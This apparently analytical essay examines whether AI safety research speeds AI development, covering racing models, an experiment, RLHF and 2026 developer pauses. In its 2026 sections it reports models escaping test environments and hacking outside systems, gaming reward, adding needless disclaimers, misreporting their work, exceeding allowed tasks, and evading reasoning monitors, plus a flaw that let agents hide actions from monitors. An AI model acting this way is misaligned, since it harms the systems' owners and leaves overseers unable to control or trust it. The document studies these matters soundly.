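The labs differ in what they demand before accepting another month of delay. Hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if it hasn't happened yet, and delay lowers the total hazard because safety research has longer to work. A racing lab slows down until one more month would no longer reduce the total by at least

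Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent, κ of 0.075 and π of one half, the threshold is about 8.3 percent a month, of which 7.5 percentage points come from the contest for the prize. Under a common rule, the threshold is 0.25 percent a month, because all labs arrive together and going faster doesn't improve any lab's odds of winning.

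Gan chose κ so that racing labs would spend half their compute on capability research, and the contest's apparent importance depends on that assumption. It also depends on the order in which one removes the causes of risk. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after making each lab count all the hazard it creates closes only 39 percent. If racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, these figures fall to 69 and 20 percent. The 18 and 69 months describe one scenario and aren't measurements of the AI industry.

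They also aren't estimates of the effect of safety research, since safety gets 5 percent of compute in all three rows. In a separate set of calculations that comes closer to measuring this effect, Gan makes safety research more productive and lets the racing labs respond.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if labs keep their old pace | Research share after they respond | Risk after they respond | Offset share |
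|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.0% | 50% | 75.0% | n/a |
| 1.25 times | 63.0% | 61% | 66.1% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 51.1% | 78% | 59.1% | 33% |
| 2 times | 31.6% | 95% | 44.0% | 29% |

The labs offset between a quarter and a third of the gain, so the world still ends up safer. The offset share falls slightly in the last row because the labs can't reduce their restraint any further, as at the performance boundary. Safety takes 5 percent of compute, and research already takes the other 95.

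When safety research becomes a quarter more productive, labs under the common rule also speed up, from 0.06 to 0.22 percent of compute. Some of the speedup would therefore occur without a race.

Making safety research less productive can also speed up the race. At three quarters of the original productivity, the labs again go to 95 percent and the risk rises to 89 percent. In this model, slowing down is worthwhile only if researchers use the extra time to make AI safer, so if safety research achieved nothing, neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down. Productive safety research can therefore create some of the restraint that later improvements remove.

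### More rivals and a rising safety threshold

In Gan's main calculations, two labs put 11 percent of compute into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. With three labs, the share rises to 50 percent and the chance of catastrophe to 75 percent. With four or five, the share reaches its maximum of 95 percent and the chance of catastrophe is 81 percent. Each added lab brings its own compute and is another rival the others can win the prize from.

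In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, more of the pool goes to speed, and the technology becomes more likely to cause a disaster. Each firm can expect to gain from building artificial general intelligence until the number of firms passes a critical level, beyond which firms race even though they expect the result to be bad. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that they do so because a firm that drops out still suffers from a disaster caused by someone else, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

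Extra resources always make the technology arrive sooner. If the number of firms is below the same critical number, they can also make it safer, because each firm has enough for both speed and safety. A safety technique that frees computing power might similarly make the technology safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many.

Safety work may even lead competitors to stop racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm passes the threshold, and more likely the further past it the firm goes. The firms' behavior depends on how dangerous it is to pass the threshold, how fast the threshold rises, and how much the firms earn in the meantime. A race is the only stable outcome when all three are low, and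 both firms pacing themselves is the only one when all three are high. In between, either can happen.

This suggests that two kinds of safety work have opposite effects on pacing. Research that raises the threshold faster makes pacing easier to sustain, presumably because firms can advance safely sooner. Research that makes it less dangerous to go beyond the threshold makes pacing harder to sustain, because low risk favours racing. Better monitoring of a system that nobody fully controls might be an example of the second kind. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their latest capabilities for a while, so the same safety result could have different effects depending on how much rivals can see of each other's capabilities.

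### An experiment on falling behind

People may not behave as these models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 online participants from 172 pairs each played a company in a race. In every round they chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a 100-unit prize.

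A winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose all their earnings. The chance of this was a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. In the 60 percent group, for example, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing all their earnings.

Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60, but they found no significant difference. A separate test of participants' willingness to gamble also didn't predict who chose Unsafe. The lower maximum risk is the closest thing in this experiment to a safety improvement, and the result shows no sign of offsetting. It doesn't rule offsetting out, because Unsafe was so profitable that people chose it often in every group, and many of them may have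 had little restraint to give up.

The findings about rivalry come from analyses the researchers hadn't planned in advance. When two players were level and a participant had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe choice by the opponent raised the participant's odds of choosing Unsafe next by about 83 percent (p = 0.002). That would raise a 50 percent chance to 65 percent.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 percent, which would turn a 50 percent chance into 43 percent. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it wasn't significant when the analysis left out the participant's first-round choice (p = 0.113). The estimated effect also reversed among people who had just chosen Unsafe against an opponent who chose Safe, with a lead making another Unsafe choice slightly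 more likely.

These figures are associations, and a player's earlier choices affect both the next choice and the size of the lead. The risk in the game also fell only on the player who took it. The experiment is stronger evidence for the idea that developers copy each other's risks than for the idea that developers who are behind take more risks.

### Do careful developers fall behind?

According to one argument made in 2026, strong safety research would also leave the most reckless developer in the lead if there were no regulation. Careful developers would adopt costly new safeguards and slow down, while reckless ones would ignore them and pull ahead. The leader would then attract more investment and use its better models to improve the next ones, so its lead would grow.

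The argument has four premises:

- More capable developers improve their systems faster.
- Careful developers move more slowly than reckless ones.
- Reckless developers are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
- Without regulation, careful developers adopt more of the safeguards that researchers recommend.

The second premise depends on the cost of the safeguard. Jensen and colleagues call this cost the safety tax and represent it with the formula

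safety = A × (compute spent on safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

The parameter A measures how productive safety spending is, and α measures how well that spending scales. A high θ means safety becomes much harder to achieve as performance rises. If θ is zero or negative, there is no tax. This might be true of self-driving cars, since few people would buy one that wasn't both capable and safe. A safeguard that customers want could put a careful developer ahead of its competitors.

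Even a positive tax may be small. In Gan's earlier model, a developer that moved 5 percentage points of its compute from capability research to safety lost a little over half a month. Putting that delay into the contest in his new model would lower one lab's chance of winning against two equal rivals from 33 to about 32 percent, while a year's delay would lower it to 17 percent. The argument's supporters acknowledge that the leading developers now have similar capabilities despite different attitudes to safety. Their first premise is that advantages accumulate, so they expect this to change, but a half-month delay would have to grow a great deal to decide the race.

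In another of Gan's calculations, a careful lab slows down much more, cutting its research to the level of the common rule, and its two rivals respond by going from 50 to 35 percent. The careful lab would have only about a 1 percent chance of winning the prize, so the argument that it falls far behind is correct. Yet the chance of catastrophe drops from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction that a rule for all three labs would bring.

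Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also expect rivals to slow down when one firm makes a believable commitment to caution, because a less urgent race gives everyone more room for safety. In Gan's model, rivals don't always slow down. If the prize is small compared with what labs would keep anyway, they respond to slight restraint by speeding up. The model also leaves out the third premise, because all its labs spend the same share on safety. If the rivals were much more dangerous than the lab that fell behind, risk would fall less and might rise.

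That premise also implies that recklessness is a fixed trait. A developer that takes risks because it is behind might take fewer after gaining the lead, as some states do in Stafford and colleagues' model. Evidence for this from laboratory experiments is mixed, and a company's culture may not change with its position.

Some evidence supports the fourth premise. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training and cited what competitors would do, which suggests that even a developer with a reputation for caution will refuse some safeguards if it has to bear the burden alone. But Gan notes that six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, which commits them to internal controls and outside audits. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, so it isn't evidence that the least careful signatory will adopt any burdensome safeguard.

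Helping cautious developers doesn't reliably make a disaster less likely either. Jensen and colleagues define a cautious developer as one that believes safety is hard to achieve. Giving a developer cheaper computing power usually reduces the chance of a disaster if that developer is much more cautious than its competitors, but often increases it if the developer is only slightly more cautious.

The argument is strongest for research that shows developers need more safeguards without making those safeguards less burdensome. It is much weaker against research that does reduce the burden, such as Anthropic's redesign of its misuse classifiers, because a careful developer then loses less by using safeguards and a reckless one has less reason to refuse them.

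## How can one tell which route is at work?

Suppose a developer adopts a new safeguard and releases its next model three months early. Any of the four routes could explain the early release. Building the safeguard might have taught the developer how to train models more efficiently, or a regulator might have approved a new use because of it. The developer might also have felt reassured by the safeguard, or hurried because a competitor had adopted the same one. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator has to change one factor and hold the rest fixed, or find a case where roughly that happened.

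### One test for each route

| Route | What to hold fixed | What to look for | What could give the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct spillover | Computing power, in a team indifferent to safety | Capability per unit of compute rises when the team uses the safety result | Better data or a better starting model; a score that measures something other than capability |
| Product value | The model and the developer's own risk limit | Sales rise, or regulators, insurers or customers permit new uses | A price cut; growing demand for AI in general |
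| Offsetting | Technology, money and rivals' positions, so that only perceived risk changes | Release dates, training scale or scope of use change, and bad news slows the developer | Public pressure; technical delays; faults that customers would dislike |
| Race effect | Conditions that affect all developers, such as the supply of chips | Rivals depart from the schedules they had before | The same news reaching every developer at once |

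The spillover test uses a team that doesn't care about safety because it has no restraint to give up. If a safety technique helps this team get better results from the same computing power, the technique must have added to its know-how. Suppose the team needs 100 units of compute to train a model to a certain score without the technique, and 80 units with it. Its capability per unit of compute has risen by 25 percent. Researchers can run this test on small models with little compute, although a technique may help large models more or less than small ones. The test also avoids the main weakness of benchmark correlations.

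The ideal test of product value would be to sell the same model with and without the safeguard to similar customers. Changes in permission to sell a model are easier to observe because they happen on specific dates. One example is the return of Fable 5 to the market after the US government lifted its export controls.

Offsetting is the hardest route to test because perceived risk seldom changes by itself. A new safeguard usually changes the actual risk too, and sometimes the product. The clearest cases are those where a developer learns that its estimate of the risk was wrong. Suppose a developer thinks its monitor catches 80 percent of dangerous actions, and an audit finds that it catches 95 percent. Neither the model nor the monitor has changed, so if the developer then trains at a larger scale, the likely reason is that it believes the risk is lower. If the audit had found 50 percent instead,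 the developer should slow down.

Bad news about risk is more useful evidence than good news, because a company that stops work usually has to explain why, while one that hurries because it feels safe has no reason to announce it. If bad news slows a developer, its beliefs about risk must affect its pace, and good news could speed it up. The two effects may differ in size, though, since an incident can stop a training run the same day, while a reassuring result may change only next year's plans.

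Identifying a race effect requires evidence about rivals' plans. A competitor's launch a week after a safety announcement is weak evidence of a race effect unless the competitor had planned to launch later. Companies rarely publish their planned launch dates, so the evidence often comes from leaks, court documents or former employees.

A single safety result can pass the tests for several routes. The developer in the accounting of pace could advance 10 units a year but holds back 3. Suppose a new technique raises its pace from 7 to 10. If a team without restraint goes from 10 to 11 when it uses the technique, direct spillover accounts for 1 unit of the gain. If the developer goes from 7 to 9 just from learning that its systems are safer, offsetting accounts for the other 2. The parts add up to the full gain only because the accounting subtracts restraint from top speed. Where the routes interact,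 their shares depend on which one an investigator removes first, as in Gan's analysis of the causes of risk in a race.

### Delay, public pressure and product faults

Offsetting can lag, so an unchanged schedule is weak evidence against it. By the time the schedule does change, the developer will also have more chips and better algorithms, and either could explain the change. Models are also late for ordinary reasons, such as a failed training run, and a company would rather tell the public that it is being careful than that it is struggling.

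A company may also slow down to satisfy politicians or the public without changing its own estimate of the risk. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI disclosed its August pause when AI companies were under increased scrutiny. In September the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of its leading model. It announced the delay a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

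Looking at which work a company slowed can help separate pressure from belief. A company that mainly wanted to look careful would probably hold back a product or something else the public can see. Fortune reported that smaller training runs and work on customer-facing products continued during OpenAI's August pause. This suggests the company was concerned about the large runs that stayed on hold, although announcing the pause could also have improved its reputation.

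Many safety faults are also product faults. Customers don't want an assistant that conceals what it did with their files, so a developer with no fear of catastrophe might still delay a model that does this. The offsetting test can't distinguish this commercial motive from fear of catastrophe unless the developer also holds back uses that have no customers, such as its own internal research.

### RLHF

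People have argued about RLHF for longer than about any other safety technique, partly because it could have sped up AI by all four routes.

The best-known evidence comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), which describes how researchers turned GPT-3, an OpenAI model trained to predict text, into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate and ranked its outputs. The researchers then used the rankings to build a reward for reinforcement learning. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

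People preferred the outputs of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. This doesn't show a hundredfold gain in capability, because the small model hadn't learned more about the world than the large one. RLHF also made models worse on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, though the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training back in. At equal size, people preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 about 85 percent of the time, but only about 71 percent of the time when GPT-3 got a prompt with examples of how to follow instructions. So a good prompt could supply part of the improvement without any RLHF.

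A team indifferent to safety would still have wanted RLHF, because it produced a much more helpful model for less than 2 percent more compute. Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3 itself. RLHF therefore passes the spillover test for following instructions and roughly fails it for knowledge and language skills. This experiment supports a modest claim for direct spillover, far below the hundredfold figure.

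The case for product value is stronger, but the size of the effect depends on what developers would have done instead. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that RLHF mattered little to companies' revenue at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also argued that the more valuable RLHF became, the more certain it was that somebody else would have developed it. He thought researchers needed a working version of RLHF before they could study better ways to supervise AI, though he didn't regard all progress on RLHF as progress on alignment.

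Critics replied that RLHF had helped produce ChatGPT, which led to heavy investment in AI. Christiano thought a ChatGPT trained by imitation would have had a similar effect, and that people would soon have noticed what language models could do in any case.

The right comparison is therefore between two chatbots built on the same model, one trained by imitation and one by RLHF. If the imitation version would have attracted 80 percent as many users, RLHF accounts for the other 20 percent, plus whatever came from reaching the market sooner. Christiano's argument is a good reason not to credit RLHF with all of ChatGPT's success, but it doesn't show that the difference was negligible, because even a small improvement in a very popular product can be worth a lot of money.

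The evidence for offsetting is much weaker. Trammell suggests that RLHF may have made some developers comfortable releasing more capable models, but he doesn't name a model that a developer withheld because of risk and then released because of RLHF. Microsoft was comfortable releasing its Bing chatbot without making good use of such techniques, which counts somewhat against the idea. Developers may also have worried mostly about embarrassment, and a company that waits until its chatbot stops insulting people is protecting its sales, even if the release also increases more serious risks.

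ChatGPT passes the race test because it changed a rival's plans, as Google's "code red" showed. RLHF accounts for only part of that reaction, for the same reason that it accounts for only part of the sales. If an imitation-trained chatbot would have alarmed Google just as much a few months later, RLHF brought the race forward by those months.

### The slowdowns of 2026

The history of RLHF includes few dated decisions in which a developer stopped or restarted work because of risk, but the events of 2026 include several. The table draws on OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and two press reports from the same year, ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*. A training environment is an automatically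 scored task that a model attempts repeatedly during reinforcement learning.

| 2026 | Developer | What it slowed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview | Resumed from an earlier version with altered environments |
| April | Anthropic | Froze changes to its training environments for about a month | Reinstated faulty environments after fixing them |
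| April to early summer | Anthropic | Moved about 150 product engineers, and some researchers, to security and related work | Most teams returned after meeting set criteria |
| After the July incidents | Anthropic | Paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks | Resumed most of the training with a new classifier |
| After the July incidents | OpenAI | Paused some frontier training for two weeks and its largest run for longer | Restarted the large run on 28 August |
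| 20 September | OpenAI | Paused training of its most capable models | Resumed on 1 October |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

In the July incidents, AI models got into real computer systems during security tests. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems in three cases.

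Anthropic slowed down in February and April, before the public knew about the incidents, so public pressure over them can't explain the slowdowns. But its account of the slowdowns dates from the end of August, when it had an obvious reason to show that it had been careful all along.

The February decision to discard three days of training also had a commercial reason. Mythos Preview had begun writing notes to a reviewer who didn't exist, and it kept adding excessive disclaimers because they earned a reward meant for honesty. Customers would have disliked both habits, and a developer could have discarded the training for that reason alone.

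The April freeze may have involved some direct spillover. Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could win by cheating. A team indifferent to safety would want to fix these too, because training on an impossible task wastes compute. To examine what can happen without such repairs, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. That experiment measured misbehaviour, but Anthropic could measure spillover by training two copies of a model with the same compute, one on repaired environments and one on unrepaired ones, and comparing their capabilities.

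Anthropic's move of staff into security looks more like a response to risk. The company had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, and it put this work ahead of research where necessary. Teams had to meet strict criteria before they returned to their old jobs, which resembles a fixed risk tolerance, where work resumes only once the risk is acceptable. But better security also protects Anthropic's models from theft, so a purely commercial company might have taken some of the same steps.

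The pause after the July incidents is better evidence of restraint. Anthropic paused only the higher-risk environments, then built a classifier to detect models that were probing the environments or escaping from them, and resumed most of the training. Some high-risk environments stayed out of use until people could review them. A technical breakdown or compute shortage probably wouldn't have stopped only the riskier work.

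Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* links OpenAI's August pause both to the hack and to early evidence that Astra might reach OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. At that level, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the pause may be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

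OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no figure, and companies have a reason to exaggerate their sacrifices. Still, the pauses show that bad news can change OpenAI's training schedule. This counts against the argument, which sceptics have made in online debates, that developers race for money and national security and would do so whatever safety researchers found. The weaker claim that commercial motives usually outweigh concern about risk fits the evidence quite well, because the pauses lasted only weeks and didn't affect most product work.

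### What a restart shows

A developer that stops because of risk and restarts after adding safeguards must have exercised some restraint. But a restart doesn't show that the risk has returned to its old level.

Suppose a developer trains its models only while it thinks the monthly chance of a serious escape is below 3 percent, and it currently believes the chance is 2 percent. An incident shows that the chance is really 6 percent, so the developer stops. It may restart when new safeguards have reduced the risk to 2.9 percent, or it may wait until the risk is 0.5 percent. Outsiders see a pause and a restart in both cases.

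Even at 2.9 percent, the actual risk is less than half what it was before the incident, although the developer now thinks the risk is higher than it thought then. So a pause can make the world safer even if the developer has a fixed risk limit and returns to it afterward. The earlier result for a fixed risk tolerance assumed that the developer's estimate was right from the start, whereas here the pause corrected a mistaken estimate.

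The choice of baseline matters too. A paused run causes no risk, so safeguards that let it restart increase risk compared with the pause, though they may reduce it compared with the original run. Calculating an offset share also requires knowing what the developer would have done without the safeguards. If it would have restarted the run after a month anyway, the safeguards account for most of the reduction in risk but little of the decision to restart.

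OpenAI published some evidence that its models had become better behaved. The hack had happened during a security evaluation, so the company took the hardest tasks from that evaluation and gave models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56 percent of tests when run without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. In a separate test, Astra refused 91.5 percent of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 percent for Sol.

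OpenAI's figures show that Astra was less likely to attempt something harmful under test conditions, but they don't measure how much damage each attempt could do. Astra was also much better at hacking, and in expert-led tests it found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turned them into working attacks. If a new model is a tenth as likely to attempt something harmful but each attempt does 20 times as much damage, the expected harm doubles.

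OpenAI also limited what people could do with Astra. At launch, it planned to give only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber features, and to let more defenders use them later. This case is useful for the offsetting test because the scope of access is easier to track than training speed. If OpenAI widens access whenever its safeguards improve, it will be giving up some of the safety gain. But it may also widen access because its filters better distinguish defenders from attackers, which could help more people without much extra risk. To tell which is happening, one would have to compare the number of new users with the rate of successful misuse.

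The second pause began 23 days after the large run restarted. A research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, even though OpenAI had strengthened its network controls in August. One incident can't establish a failure rate, but this one shows that the August safeguards hadn't removed the risk and that OpenAI was again willing to stop when it learned this.

Before resuming in October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found unknown software flaws and ways to reach the internet, which the company says it fixed. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company moved training and evaluation into offline environments. According to ANI's report, the company found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so harder routes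 may exist.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had also found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. So there is good evidence that OpenAI closed some dangerous gaps, but much weaker evidence about how much risk remained.

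### From GPT-6.1 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October for use in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond the tasks it was allowed to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that for safety and alignment "there's a trade-off" and that the model hadn't quite met the company's standard.

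OpenAI gave up a planned product after bad test results, which is the sign of offsetting to look for. But both faults would also have annoyed customers, and the company had just paused training and was about to meet the president. If OpenAI kept using GPT-6.1 freely for its own research, it was probably more concerned about customers than about the model's behaviour in general.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out 50 days later. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) compares it with GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, and Mowshowitz quotes the main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The new model performed about as well on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested and, in at least some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI says it applied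 its strongest safeguards yet.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 partly because of concerns about honest reporting. GPT-6.2 was worse than GPT-6 at one part of honest reporting, but the quoted findings don't include the most important comparison, which is whether it was better than GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have improved the model until it met an unchanged standard, or accepted a lower standard with stronger monitoring. Mowshowitz thinks similar scores suggest OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow as models improve.

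The release therefore doesn't prove that the risk had returned to its level before the September pause. Better safeguards may have reduced it, while greater capability and less reliable monitoring may have increased it. The two releases also involved different dangers, because GPT-6.2 was the first model OpenAI released to the public that met its High threshold for AI self-improvement.

Product value could also explain part of the timing. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* had described the model to businesses as the "most intelligent and aligned model" in the world, so the company evidently expects alignment to help sales. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also from OpenAI, focuses on professional work and lower costs. Neither document shows that a safety improvement won any customers. Showing that would require evidence of what businesses bought when models were equally capable and cost the same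 but differed in alignment.

### Did rivals' schedules move?

Bloomberg notes that GPT-6.2 appeared days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. OpenAI said the model beat Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. One would expect this from close competitors, but it is evidence of a race effect only if OpenAI had planned to release the model later. OpenAI had just withdrawn an update and would have wanted to replace it soon anyway.

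There is clearer evidence of one developer's safety work slowing another. Anthropic says OpenAI's disclosure of its July incident prompted the investigation in which Anthropic found its own three cases. The disclosure also convinced Anthropic that it should harden its test environments. Anthropic then paused evaluations and some of its training, which counts as a race effect, though one that reduced speed.

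It also shows why investigators need to treat the two kinds of evidence separately. OpenAI's disclosure gave Anthropic information about a danger they shared, but no technique that would help it compete. A published safeguard that makes deployment easier could have the opposite effect. If both companies slow down in the same month, an investigator needs to find out whether one is reacting to the other or both have learned the same thing about their models.

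### A risk limit that depends on the competition

Many companies once had written policies that resembled a fixed risk tolerance. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of 12 AI companies. Nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Meta's policy, for example, was to stop development if a model reached a critical level of risk that the company couldn't reduce.

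Most of these policies left room for judgement, so they weren't quite fixed limits. OpenAI required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and decided for itself what was sufficient. In August 2026, while its largest run was on hold, it was also rewriting the policy that defines its risk thresholds. If a company changes its safeguards and its limit at about the same time, an outsider can't tell which change allowed work to resume.

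Anthropic was one of the eight companies with conditions for halting development. In February 2026, it replaced its pause commitment with a policy under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

This differs from a fixed tolerance, and the difference matters for the tests. Suppose Anthropic estimates the risk of a training run at 5 percent and considers 3 percent acceptable. It would stop under a fixed limit, but under the new policy it might stop if it were a year ahead of its competitors and continue if it were only a month ahead, even with the same risk estimate. Gan's racing labs behave similarly, because competing for the prize makes them accept more danger before slowing down.

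A safety result could then speed up Anthropic without lowering its estimate of the risk. If somebody published a safeguard that let a trailing developer deploy a stronger model, Anthropic's lead would shrink, and it might no longer feel bound to pause. An observer who saw only the safeguard and the acceleration might mistake this race effect for offsetting. To tell the two apart, one would have to record Anthropic's estimates of its lead and of the risk, and see which one changed.

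Anthropic has still slowed some of its work since the policy changed, with the security effort in April and the pause after the July incidents. These slowdowns were partial and probably set the company back much less than a full halt to development would, so they don't show what it would do if only a full halt would be safe enough. Anthropic distinguishes putting safety before speed inside one company from pacing the whole field, which it says requires coordination between government and industry.

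If Anthropic makes decisions the way the policy describes, similar bad news should slow it more when it is further ahead. Outsiders can't yet check this because Anthropic's account of the 2026 slowdowns gives no estimate of the company's lead at the time of any of them.

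## Which remedy fits which route?

A remedy for one route can leave the others open. If the researchers who studied induction heads had not shared their findings, the designers of H3 could not have used them. Anthropic released Fable 5 because it trusted its own classifiers, so keeping research secret in the same way would not have affected that decision.

| Remedy | Route it addresses | Main gap |
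|---|---|---|
| Choose projects with little capability use, or withhold results | Direct spillover | The developer can still sell the safeguard or feel reassured by it |
| Limit computing power or deployment | Product value | New know-how gets more out of the same compute |
| Get independent estimates of risk and limit the pace | Offsetting | The estimates may be wrong, and rivals may not face the limit |
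| Bind all developers to one rule | Race effect | A rule that is too loose is too loose for everyone |

### Choosing projects and withholding results

The obvious way to avoid direct spillover is to do safety research that does little to improve capabilities. Guest and colleagues advise public funders to look for work with the highest ratio of risk reduction to usefulness. Their examples include research on honesty, on detecting unusual behaviour, on systems that avoid gaining more power than they need, and on model organisms of misalignment. Companies have weaker reasons to pay for such work, because usefulness is easier to measure than risk and other people would bear much of the harm from a disaster.

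This advice also helps a little with product value, since a funder that pays for usefulness mostly pays for work that customers already reward. But it is hard to apply, because reviewers of the paper disagreed about some of its examples, and a funder with a large budget will run out of the best projects and have to accept lower ratios. Guest and colleagues suggest consulting outside experts and making applicants explain in detail how a project reduces risk, so that critics can challenge the explanation. This should catch capabilities work presented as safety work. It probably wouldn't have caught the induction-head study, because the capability use came later and from another team.

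Researchers can also share a risky finding only with people who are building safeguards. Guest and colleagues say the UK's AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had shown some intention of helping with this. But other scientists then can't check the finding or build on it, and Guest and colleagues think secrecy will often be the wrong choice.

Secrecy is even less effective against offsetting. Trammell points out that a safety improvement usually has no effect unless the developer knows about it and uses it, so researchers usually can't hide it from the developer without losing the benefit.

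The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposes in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) that companies spend a minimum share of their compute, for example 25 percent, on safety research and publish the code and results. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the full cost but share the benefits with its competitors.

Withholding an accidental discovery keeps it from people who would use it to build stronger systems. Publishing safety research removes a company's reason to pass off capability research as safety research, but any real spillover then reaches every developer. The group would therefore start with a minimum of about 5 percent, low enough to be acceptable even if all of it went to capabilities, and raise the minimum once the research seemed to be mostly about safety. Publishing can also make the research less useful, because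 companies may keep their best code out of experiments they have to publish.

In the group's example, a company uses 70 percent of its compute to serve customers, 25 percent for published safety research and 5 percent for capability research. The safety research advances capabilities as much as putting another 5 percent of compute into capability research would. If the pace of research grows with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes in his models, the company advances capabilities at 45 percent of the pace it would reach by putting half its compute into capability research. Without the spillover, it would advance them at 32 percent of that pace. So a strict limit on compute can slow a developer a lot even if its safety research has a large side effect on capabilities.

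### Limiting scale and deployment

A limit on research compute weakens the link between sales and faster development. How much it weakens that link depends on whether the limit is a share of all compute or a fixed amount.

Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses 50 for capability research. A rule cuts the research share to 5 percent, which leaves 5 units. If a popular safeguard then helps the company afford twice as much compute, its research gets 10 units. To get back to 50, it would need 1,000 units in total. If its compute doubled every six months, growing from 100 units to 1,000 would take about 20 months. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, notes that a lab under such a rule could invest more to restore its speed. A fixed limit on the amount of research compute would prevent that, but it would be harder on a growing company.

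Limits on deployment act earlier, by reducing sales. The AI Futures Project prefers to let companies keep earning, so it would require them to use a minimum share of their compute to serve customers. But a company could use those customers to help its research, for example by paying one to generate training data and send it back. The group would ban companies from buying such data or training on customers' data, and would have auditors with the same access as a privileged employee check that they comply.

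Another proposal covers speedups that involve no sales, such as a developer using its own coding assistant for research. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing companies to use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Customers could then get the new model before the developer's researchers did. Auditors would have to decide which uses count as AI research, and the group thinks they could learn to do this.

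None of these limits removes direct spillover, because a technique that gets more out of the same compute still speeds up a company that stays within the limit. Regulators would have to measure capabilities and tighten the limit as techniques improved, and companies might respond by training their models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project expects auditors to catch most such attempts.

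### Independent estimates of risk

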